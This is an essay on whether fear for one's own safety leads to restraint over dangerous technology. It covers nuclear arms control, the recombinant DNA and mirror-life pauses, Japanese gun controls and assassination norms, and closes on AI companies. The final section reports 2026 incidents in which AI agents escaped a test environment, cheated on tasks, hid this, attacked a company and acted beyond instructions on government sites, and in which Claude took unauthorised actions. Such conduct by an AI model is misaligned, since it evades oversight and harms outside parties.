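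Reagan's dread of nuclear war probably made him more willing to negotiate, but he wrote about a ruined Kansas and a war that must never happen, not about his own death. The 1987 treaty also covered only a few per cent of the two countries' warheads, and he kept the rest of the American ones because he believed they protected Americans. Fear of nuclear war can be a reason to keep nuclear weapons as well as to give them up. Nixon had renounced germ weapons partly because nuclear arms made them unnecessary. Reagan had no comparable substitute for the nuclear arsenal, though he hoped to create one by building a missile shield.

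South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Its government destroyed its six bombs around 1990, as the Soviet threat in the region faded and apartheid was ending. It wanted to escape international isolation, and some historians suspect it also did not want to hand the bombs to a Black-led government. If so, the white elite's desire to protect its own position played some part, but so did outside pressure.

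### Shelters for leaders

Governments have tried to protect their leaders from nuclear war. The American military built a bunker inside Raven Rock, a mountain in Pennsylvania, and Congress had a secret one beneath a hotel in West Virginia. Soviet leaders had deep shelters in and around Moscow. The shelters also supported deterrence, because an enemy could not expect to escape retaliation by killing everyone able to order it.

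Shelters gave limited protection. Missiles could arrive within half an hour, or sooner from nearby submarines. The Air Force wanted a 60-megaton bomb partly to crack open bunkers like Raven Rock, so each side's shelters gave the other a reason to want larger weapons. Places were also scarce. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly gave back his pass when he learned there was none for his wife.

There is little evidence that bunkers made leaders more willing to risk war. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev behaved in October 1962 as if a bunker would save what he cared about. Leaders' distance from test sites probably mattered more, because it let them order tests whose worst fallout landed on other people.

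### Arms limits and testing in late 2026

The United States and Russia now have no mutual limit on their deployed long-range nuclear warheads for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) explain in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. New START, which capped each side at 1,550, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September the Kremlin was still calling for talks to begin, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

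On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had said the same in 1985, as Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. President Trump said that giving up nuclear weapons is "not an easy thing to do".

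Trump also wants a missile shield called Golden Dome. Xi and Putin condemned it in May as a threat to strategic stability, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026). A working shield would insulate a whole country from missile attack, and rivals might worry that its leaders would be less afraid to attack them.

A treaty adopted in 1996 would ban underground tests as well. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it but it is still not in force, and that the voluntary moratorium the largest nuclear powers have observed since the 1990s is now in doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered the military to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) describes the confusion over whether he meant explosions or only missiles.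 The United States suspects China of secret underground tests and recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

Underground nuclear tests release little fallout if they go as planned, so fallout is no longer the main argument for restraint. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) cites specialists who warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with American knowledge of nuclear weapons.

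## Scientists who paused their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists work close to the dangerous microbes they study, whereas the designers of hydrogen bombs tested them far from home. Twice, biologists have set aside some of their own experiments before anyone was hurt. In the 1970s they deferred certain work on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species. In 2024 a group that included people who had hoped to create "mirror" bacteria asked everyone to abandon the idea.

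Recombinant DNA became practical in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with bacterial enzymes. One of these enzymes leaves sticky ends that join to any other DNA cut the same way. This let researchers splice a toad's gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene as it multiplied. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried about what would happen if an altered strain escaped.

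### Berg's deferred experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to join the virus to bacterial genes and see whether it could carry them into animal cells (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, wanted to know whether *E. coli* could copy the virus's DNA.

Mertz described the work at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June 1971 one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Berg's group planned to put it into a bacterium that lives in people. Berg told Discover magazine that he was annoyed at first and told Pollack to go to hell. Then he decided he could not be sure the experiment was completely safe.

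That autumn Berg postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held back because he could not rule out a risk to himself and his staff. No law restricted the experiment, the press had not heard of it, and the colleagues who objected had no power to stop him. This case comes closer than any of the earlier ones to restraint driven by physical self-preservation alone.

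The evidence has weaknesses. The library's account is a later summary, and in the interview Berg did not say whose safety he had in mind. According to Distillations magazine, Mertz worried instead that success might lead to eugenics. Biologists at the time were also fairly relaxed about infection. They handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

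Berg didn't give up much either. He dropped one step of one project, published his method of joining DNA in 1972, and won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

### The 1974 letter

Berg organised a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973. The participants found no evidence that any known virus in their laboratories caused human cancer, and several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 showed no sign of extra cancers. One speaker, Francis Black of Yale, thought five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for controlling cancer. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the research.

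By that summer Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in California had put a spliced plasmid into *E. coli*, making the bacteria resistant to antibiotics. When Boyer described the work at a conference, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger to laboratory workers and the public. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. One of them, David Baltimore, recalled of certain experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all", according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology.

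In July the group published a letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to write safety rules.

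The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The Ethyl company and DuPont had promised to stop selling their products if someone proved them harmful. By contrast, Berg's group stopped before asking for evidence, even though its members expected to lose some worthwhile science.

A biologist who paused alone would have lost discoveries to competitors, so it mattered that the letter asked everyone to stop. Boyer and Cohen both signed, though they had the most obvious lead to lose. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to stop experiments he had already begun. The National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed, though nobody could have checked secret military laboratories such as the Soviet Union's. Some researchers had broken a similar promise a few years earlier, after Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist,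 began sharing hybrid viruses only with those who agreed to take precautions.

### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. On the second day, Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the pause. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

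The biologists had little new evidence, because they had stopped the experiments that would have settled the question, but they now had a way to proceed. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, promoted using weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could combine these with physical barriers and match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment.

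On the third evening, three lawyers spoke, including Roger Dworkin, who told the scientists that they could be liable if their work injured anyone. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, Dworkin (1978) recalls that this point, elementary to any lawyer, struck them as "novel, shocking, and frightening". He also told them that the labour secretary might end up with authority over their research. The organisers worked on their statement for most of that night, and several told him the next day that the session had strongly influenced it. Dworkin had a motive to exaggerate his influence, but Fredrickson also writes that the lawyers made the scientists more determined to show they could regulate themselves.

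Dworkin concluded that the only policy considerations the scientists understood were "the twin terrors of personal liability and external control". Those fears probably made the rules stricter, but they don't explain the pause well. Dworkin spoke seven months after the moratorium began and more than three years after Berg put off his experiment. Legislators drafted their bills after Asilomar. Some biologists may have foreseen in 1974 that politicians would intervene, but the letter doesn't mention this. It warns that altered bacteria might spread among people, animals and plants, and might cause cancer.

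On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the full statement, among them Watson and Cohen. The pause had lasted just over seven months from the letter to the vote, although Dworkin calls it a two-year moratorium. The scientists continued to rule out some of the most dangerous experiments, which may be why *Issues in Science and Technology* says the meeting extended the moratorium.

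NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and showers. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but in February 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed one that required inspections. NIH relaxed the rules substantially from the end of 1978, after specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous.

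### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other. Both have the same atoms joined in the same order, but they interact differently with other molecules, much as a left-handed glove fits only a left hand. One form of carvone, for example, smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life.

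Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain why such a bacterium might be so harmful. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. To mount a full defence, the body cuts a microbe's proteins into fragments and displays them to immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system kills them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying until they killed the host.

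The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Some nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria could probably find food outdoors. In the worst case, they would spread through soil and water and repeatedly infect people, animals and crops around the world.

### The 2024 warning

Biologists published a warning about mirror organisms in 1992, but it didn't deter others. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite, as Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That year the foundation awarded nearly $4 million to researchers in San Diego and at Yale who aimed to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research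 Service (2025). Chinese and European funders supported related work.

Those biologists would have been as vulnerable as anyone else to a mirror bacterium, but they had not yet examined the danger closely. Someone at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested investigating it, and in 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who did. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm faded as synthetic biologists discussed their goal with specialists in other fields.

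In December 2024, 38 scientists published their conclusions in Science with a 299-page technical report. Some of them had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards it. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious, but they now recommended that nobody make mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

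The scientists changed their minds in private discussions before most people had heard of mirror life, so outside pressure cannot explain the change. The public hardly reacted when they announced it. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who heard about the findings in advance, had expected an outcry. "It was shocking to me when nobody really noticed it," she said in Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*.

### Support and dissent since 2025

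By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed an appeal to prevent the creation of mirror life. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that scientists discussed the risks at meetings in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere, and that several American funders said they would not support attempts to create mirror organisms. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to a list of subjects with potential for misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one.

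Official advisers mostly want governments to act early. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international safeguards well before anyone can create a mirror organism. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* urges the United States to work openly with rivals, especially China, because secrecy would not work and cooperating only with allies could provoke the competition that everyone should avoid. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) still described mirror life as perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

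Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated or premature. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, expects a mirror bacterium to be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and to survive poorly, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The evidence on immunity is also incomplete. Immune systems partly rely on sugars whose handedness varies between species, so they may recognise more of a mirror bacterium than the warning suggests. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist who supports a ban, wants laboratories to test this, which they could do without making any organism. His group's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

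Other critics accept the danger but fear that a ban would cover too much. Mirror molecules can make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her colleagues recommended no new limits on most of this research, but they wanted to stop people from making certain large components that would bring scientists closer to building a mirror cell. Biotechnology companies could use some of these components to manufacture drugs, and specialists disagree about whether to allow them. At a debate in Geneva in 2026, Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Swiss science foundation, argued for a few narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping global framework (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)).

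### Why it was cheap to stop

Research towards mirror bacteria was easy to give up. Only a handful of groups had worked on it, with modest grants, and any reward was at least a decade away. No company would have lost a factory or customers. Chemists could still make mirror medicines without mirror bacteria, and synthetic biologists could go on trying to build ordinary cells. Funders agreed that the work should stop, so a scientist who refused would have struggled to find money. Ireland writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that by July 2026 nobody was known to be trying to make mirror bacteria.

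Scientists gave up more by pausing recombinant DNA work than by pausing work on mirror life. The technique already worked, many laboratories wanted to use it, and the next discoveries were months away instead of decades. They had other experiments to do, and a small profession that depended on one main funder could hold its members to an agreement. But the general pause lasted only seven months, and Dworkin noticed that nobody at Asilomar considered giving up the technique. He thought even this unusually early meeting had come too late, because the method already existed and had excited people.

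The mirror-life group acted before anyone had a working method. That made restraint easier, but it also makes their decision a weak test of self-preservation. Nobody knows whether they would have stopped if one of them had been a month from success and a company had been waiting to buy the result.

### Their own survival or everyone's

Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist at Yale who helped write the warning, said that escaped mirror bacteria "could be devastating for the entire world" (AAI (2025)). Such a disaster would threaten Medzhitov and his family too. A biologist would therefore want every laboratory to stop whether he cared only about himself or about all humanity, so we can't infer his motive from his recommendation.

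The two motives differ in strength when the probability of disaster is low. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. A selfish scientist might accept that chance of dying for a great discovery. If she gives all 8 billion lives equal weight, the same risk amounts to 8 million deaths on average. Adamala and her colleagues put no number on the risk. They wrote that they could not rule out the worst case and that the limited benefits did not justify the risk. This fits concern for everyone somewhat better, but a selfish scientist might have stopped too, because she would have given up so little.

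Their ages also suggest a motive beyond self-preservation. If mirror life is 10 to 30 years off, a biologist who was 60 in 2024 would be between 70 and 90 when it arrived. But younger colleagues have more to fear from it, and older ones may have feared for their children.

Berg's decision in 1971 is easier to interpret, because the danger was greatest for the people working in his own laboratory. If he had feared only for himself, he could have left the work to his students or sent it to a more secure laboratory. Instead, he postponed it for everyone in the group. His own safety may have been a reason to hesitate, but it does not explain why he spent the next three years persuading other laboratories to consider the risk.

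## Weapons that threatened rulers: firearms in Japan, crossbows and assassination

Berg postponed his own experiment, but a ruler who fears a weapon has an easier option. He can keep it and take it away from other people. He has a strong reason to do this when the weapon is easy to use. A farmer can learn to fire a gun in a few weeks and then kill a nobleman who has trained with a sword since childhood, so the gun threatens the nobleman's rank as well as his life. Kings and shoguns had no regulator or court above them, so if they limited such weapons, they probably did so for their own reasons.

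### Perrin's claim about Japan

By the traditional account, Portuguese traders brought matchlocks, guns fired by a burning cord, to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan was in a long civil war, and its smiths were copying the guns within two years. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, writes that one side took 10,000 gunners into a battle in 1575, though historians now suspect there were fewer. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the war and in 1603 became shogun, the military ruler who governed in the emperor's name. His family held power until 1868.

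Watt was reviewing *Giving Up the Gun*, a book by Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College. Perrin claimed that the Japanese gave up guns for more than two centuries and went back to swords, spears and bows. In Watt's summary, the main reason was probably that the samurai, the hereditary warriors, hated facing peasants who had quickly learned to shoot. According to *Forgetting About the Gun* (2020), an essay on a martial arts blog, Perrin's real interest was nuclear disarmament, and he wanted to show that people could choose to abandon a powerful weapon.

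The shoguns controlled the people who made guns. As Kirkus Reviews noted, Perrin did not think the shoguns had banned guns outright. Galindo García (2026) describes the controls in *Tools and regalia*. In 1607 Ieyasu's government made the town of Nagahama the only authorised place to manufacture guns and gunpowder. Its gunsmiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first telling officials in Edo, now Tokyo. A magistrate later paid them a salary even when they made nothing, so that they would not look for customers of their own. Smiths elsewhere, notably in the port of Sakai, kept working anyway.

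### Guns in the villages

Historians of Japan mostly reject Perrin's story. *Giving Up the Gun* (Enomoto 2018), an article that disputes Perrin's book and borrows its title, collects their evidence. In 1687, villagers in Matsumoto, a domain ruled by a lord under the shogun, owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. Villagers used guns mainly to hunt and to drive boar and deer from their crops.

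In 1637 peasants in the south-west rose against their lords, and the shogunate needed about 120,000 men to defeat them. One lord then confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area. The shogunate soon replaced him, and in 1639 the new lord gave the guns back. A ruling class terrified of peasants with guns is unlikely to have allowed that.

Warriors did not despise guns either. They turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools and instructional scrolls, and in 1620 the shogun added a gun salute to his New Year ceremonies. Galindo García cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns circulated during the Tokugawa period.

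Many historians think that peace explains the decline of gunmaking better than the samurai's pride does. Conrad Totman wrote that guns "went out of style because war ended" (quoted by lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*). Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, points out that the lords' domains survived almost as separate states but no longer fought one another. None needed better weapons, and the country's rulers wanted stability. But the historian Alexander Astroth argues that the shoguns ended gunmaking on purpose.

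Judging by production figures, peace and regulation both seem to have contributed to the decline of gunmaking. Sakai's gunsmiths made 3,883 guns in 1653, fifteen years after the last serious fighting, and farmers were still buying them, so peace alone had not put the gunsmiths out of business. Output fell to about 500 guns a year by around 1700. Galindo García finds that the steepest falls followed rules introduced in the region around Edo in 1657 and extended to the whole country in the 1680s.

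### Whose guns the shoguns feared

The Tokugawa did control who could make and own guns, which is the part of Perrin's claim that holds up. They had most to fear from the great lords, some of whom had fought against Ieyasu. From 1635 they made the lords travel regularly to Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the roads to the city looked especially for guns being brought in, which could arm a revolt there, and for women leaving, since a lord whose wife fled might be planning to rebel.

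The shoguns also needed the lords' armies, so they could disarm the lords only so far. *Forgetting About the Gun* describes periodic reminders that every lord had to keep muskets and drill his men with them. The lord of Mibu, for example, had to store 80 guns in case the shogun went to war. Other lords wanted more guns than the government allowed. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then built a hidden works on his own land, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's transport ministry.

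Enomoto thinks the rules for commoners, many of which concerned swords, were meant to mark class differences and discourage private violence, not to disarm anyone. Such rules would still help a warrior class protect its rank. No foreign power, court or popular movement forced the shoguns to limit gunmaking, so Japan is a good candidate for a case in which rulers restrained a weapon purely to protect their own position.

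The shogun also gave up little by restricting firearms. He kept his own guns and had already beaten his rivals, so he lost only the chance of better weapons. Flintlocks, which use a spark from a flint instead of a burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643, but MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* notes that matchlocks remained the country's main firearm for more than three centuries. Relying on matchlocks did little harm while no foreign enemy came. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country, and they eventually rearmed.

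One Japanese custom did restrain the rulers themselves. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and peasants would not shoot at each other. Villagers sometimes took guns to protests but fired them only as signals. The lords held back largely out of self-interest, because a lord who shot his own peasants risked losing his legitimacy. But they also answered to the shogunate, which by the mid-eighteenth century generally prohibited them from using guns against peasants who had not used guns first.

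### The crossbow canon of 1139

In April 1139 Pope Innocent II held a council at the Lateran basilica in Rome. At least 500 churchmen attended, according to Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Second Lateran Council*. The council's twenty-ninth canon, or church law, condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God". It imposed anathema, a solemn expulsion from the Church, only on those who practised this art against Christians.

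A popular explanation is that the council was protecting knights. A crossbow could pierce armour, and a commoner needed little training to use one. The website uCatholic presents the canon as a response to this threat to the social order. If this explanation were right, the canon would resemble the samurai's supposed objection to guns.

The evidence for this reading is weak. The council condemned ordinary bows along with crossbows, although bows were ancient and took years to master. It also banned tournaments, the knights' favourite sport, and denied church burial to men who died in them. Churchmen had been trying for more than a century to limit fighting among Christians, and the canon fits that campaign at least as well. Many bishops came from noble families and may also have wanted to protect their relatives, but that reason does not appear in the canon.

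Most rulers ignored the council's ban, whatever its purpose. *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish study of the Church's thinking on war, concludes that it seems to have had little effect. Conrad III of Germany reportedly obeyed it, but other kings kept hiring crossbowmen for their wars against Christians. Richard I of England, one of those kings, died in 1199 after a crossbow bolt hit him during a siege in France.

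Richard's death shows that the danger to rulers was real, but rulers kept using crossbows. A prince who dismissed his crossbowmen was no safer from his enemy's, and he was more likely to lose. The pope could threaten princes with damnation but had no practical way to make them all disarm together. In 1215 English barons did get King John to promise, in Magna Carta, to send his foreign crossbowmen home, but only by rebelling.

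Kings were much more willing to disarm their subjects. In 1541 Henry VIII's parliament barred most people with an income below £100 a year from keeping a crossbow or handgun, while Henry and his richest subjects kept their guns. The law made exceptions near the coast and the Scottish border, where the king needed armed men. Its aims included making commoners practise with the longbow, which was still important to English armies, and reducing robbery and murder.

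A ruler who takes a weapon from his subordinates becomes safer and loses very little, but one who gives it up himself may lose his next war. The same difference helps explain why the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty appealed to the nuclear powers. It let five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, with only a vague duty to negotiate disarmament, while every other member promised never to acquire any.

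### Why rulers stopped killing each other

The norm against assassinating foreign leaders is a harder test, because a ruler who follows it gives up a weapon he could use himself. European rulers once used assassination fairly freely. Venice's governing council hired poisoners, and Philip II of Spain offered a reward for killing William of Orange, the leader of the Dutch revolt. A gunman shot William dead in 1584. In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More imagined a wise people who paid for the murder of enemy princes because it spared thousands of innocent soldiers.

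By the eighteenth century most European governments regarded assassination as disgraceful. In *Norms and Security* (2000), the political scientist Ward Thomas attributes this change partly to moral ideas. Jurists such as Hugo Grotius condemned killers who betrayed a victim's trust, and Europeans increasingly thought of war as a contest between states, in which a king was not personally guilty of a crime.

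Thomas argues that the norm against assassination also suited the powerful. Large states could afford large armies, so they gained from settling disputes on the battlefield. Assassination needs only one determined person, which makes it attractive to the weak. The norm also protected the rulers who upheld it. They could send thousands of conscripts to die while treating an attack on themselves as an outrage, which is hard to defend on moral grounds alone.

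Governments sometimes obeyed the norm against assassinating foreign leaders even when breaking it might have helped them. In 1806, while Britain was at war with France, a man offered to kill Napoleon. Charles James Fox, the British foreign secretary, had him detained and warned the French. Fox may have found the idea repulsive. The risk to him from French assassins was small compared with what Britain stood to gain from Napoleon's death, so his decision is better evidence of honour than of self-preservation.

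Few leaders in these cases gave their own safety as a reason for restraint as plainly as President Kennedy reportedly did. In 1961 he asked a journalist, Tad Szulc, what he would think if the United States had Fidel Castro assassinated. Szulc objected, and Kennedy said he agreed. Kennedy's aide Richard Goodwin later told Senate investigators that the president had added that if Americans got into such things, "we would all be targets".

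But the CIA went on plotting to kill Castro while Kennedy was president. The investigators found at least eight plots between 1960 and 1965 and could not establish whether Kennedy had known of them. Whether or not he knew, his fear did not stop his government from plotting. President Ford banned political assassination by American officials in 1976, after the press and the Senate had exposed the plots, so outside pressure helped produce the formal rule.

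Ford's ban, which later presidents renewed, does not define assassination. American lawyers have generally held that the ban doesn't cover killing an enemy commander in war or in self-defence. In 1986 American aircraft bombed the compound of the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who survived, and in 2003 the United States opened its invasion of Iraq with a failed attempt to kill Saddam Hussein from the air.

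### Killing leaders in the 2020s

In 2000, Thomas already thought the norm against assassination was weakening. Terrorists and guerrillas did not fight on battlefields where large armies had the advantage, so powerful states gained less from a rule that kept violence there. Drones and accurate missiles have since made it easier for those states to kill a particular person from far away.

In January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior generals, near Baghdad airport. Israel killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, in Tehran in July 2024, and Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in Beirut that September. None of the three led a state, but in August 2025 an Israeli strike killed Ahmed al-Rahawi, the prime minister of the Houthi government, which controls much of Yemen but is recognised by few countries.

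Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was a different kind of target because he headed an established state. In June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, President Trump wrote that the United States would not kill him, "at least not for now". An air strike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

The norm therefore no longer reliably protects the leader of a weaker state that is at war with a much stronger one. Governments still call these killings self-defence or acts of war rather than assassination, which suggests that some of the old disapproval remains, though it gives the target little protection.

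Leaders of more equal powers may still have an understanding that they won't kill each other. Naftali Bennett, a former Israeli prime minister, said that Vladimir Putin promised him in March 2022 not to kill Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The promise may have been worthless, since Ukraine's security service said in 2024 that it had broken up a Russian plot to assassinate him. Russia is also far stronger than Ukraine, so Putin may have thought he could break the norm safely.

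Even powerful leaders can face retaliation. In November 2024 American prosecutors charged a man with planning to murder Trump on Iran's orders, which Iran denied. If Trump believed the charge, the threat did not make him spare Khamenei, and it may have given him another reason to strike. No government is known to have killed the sitting leader of a nuclear-armed country. The mutual fear that discourages nuclear war also helps protect those leaders.

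## Companies building advanced AI

The heads of AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and several of them have said that it could kill everyone, including themselves. A shogun who feared guns could protect himself by keeping his own and controlling everyone else's. If the company heads are right about the danger, controlling who else has superintelligence would not keep them safe, and neither would a bunker or a vaccine.

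Several leaders of AI companies have warned for years that the technology could threaten human survival, while continuing to build it. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that December he helped found OpenAI. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months, and registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. That May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

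The earliest concern recorded in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is Amodei's. In 2013, before he worked in technology, he was already debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Altman, Musk and Amodei all feared the technology, and each responded by starting a company to build it.

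### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents broke out of a closed test environment to cheat on their tasks and hid what they were doing. OpenAI temporarily halted development. Later that month, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development.

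Anthropic paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules. The next week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, echoed the warning.

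On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was speeding up its own development, because companies were using each generation of models to build the next. The second was that he thought a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call within a day.

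The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to take on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of employees. Limits on the speed of progress would wait for agreement among companies and, later, among governments. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage. DuPont had likewise wanted limits on CFCs that also applied to its competitors.

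OpenAI paused again two weeks later. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, the agents found information from the financial regulator and reposted it elsewhere. The information was already public, but the company thought the incidents serious enough to warn the agencies. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards.

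### What the companies have held back

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on AI. Anthropic also announced new limits on itself. The table lists what Anthropic and OpenAI have held back in 2026.

| Company and date | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Development of its models | It resumed before September |
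| Anthropic, by 1 September | Some training | Other training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at least | Other research |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Sales of existing models |
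| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days, as an experiment | Research with older models |

Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) while it strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

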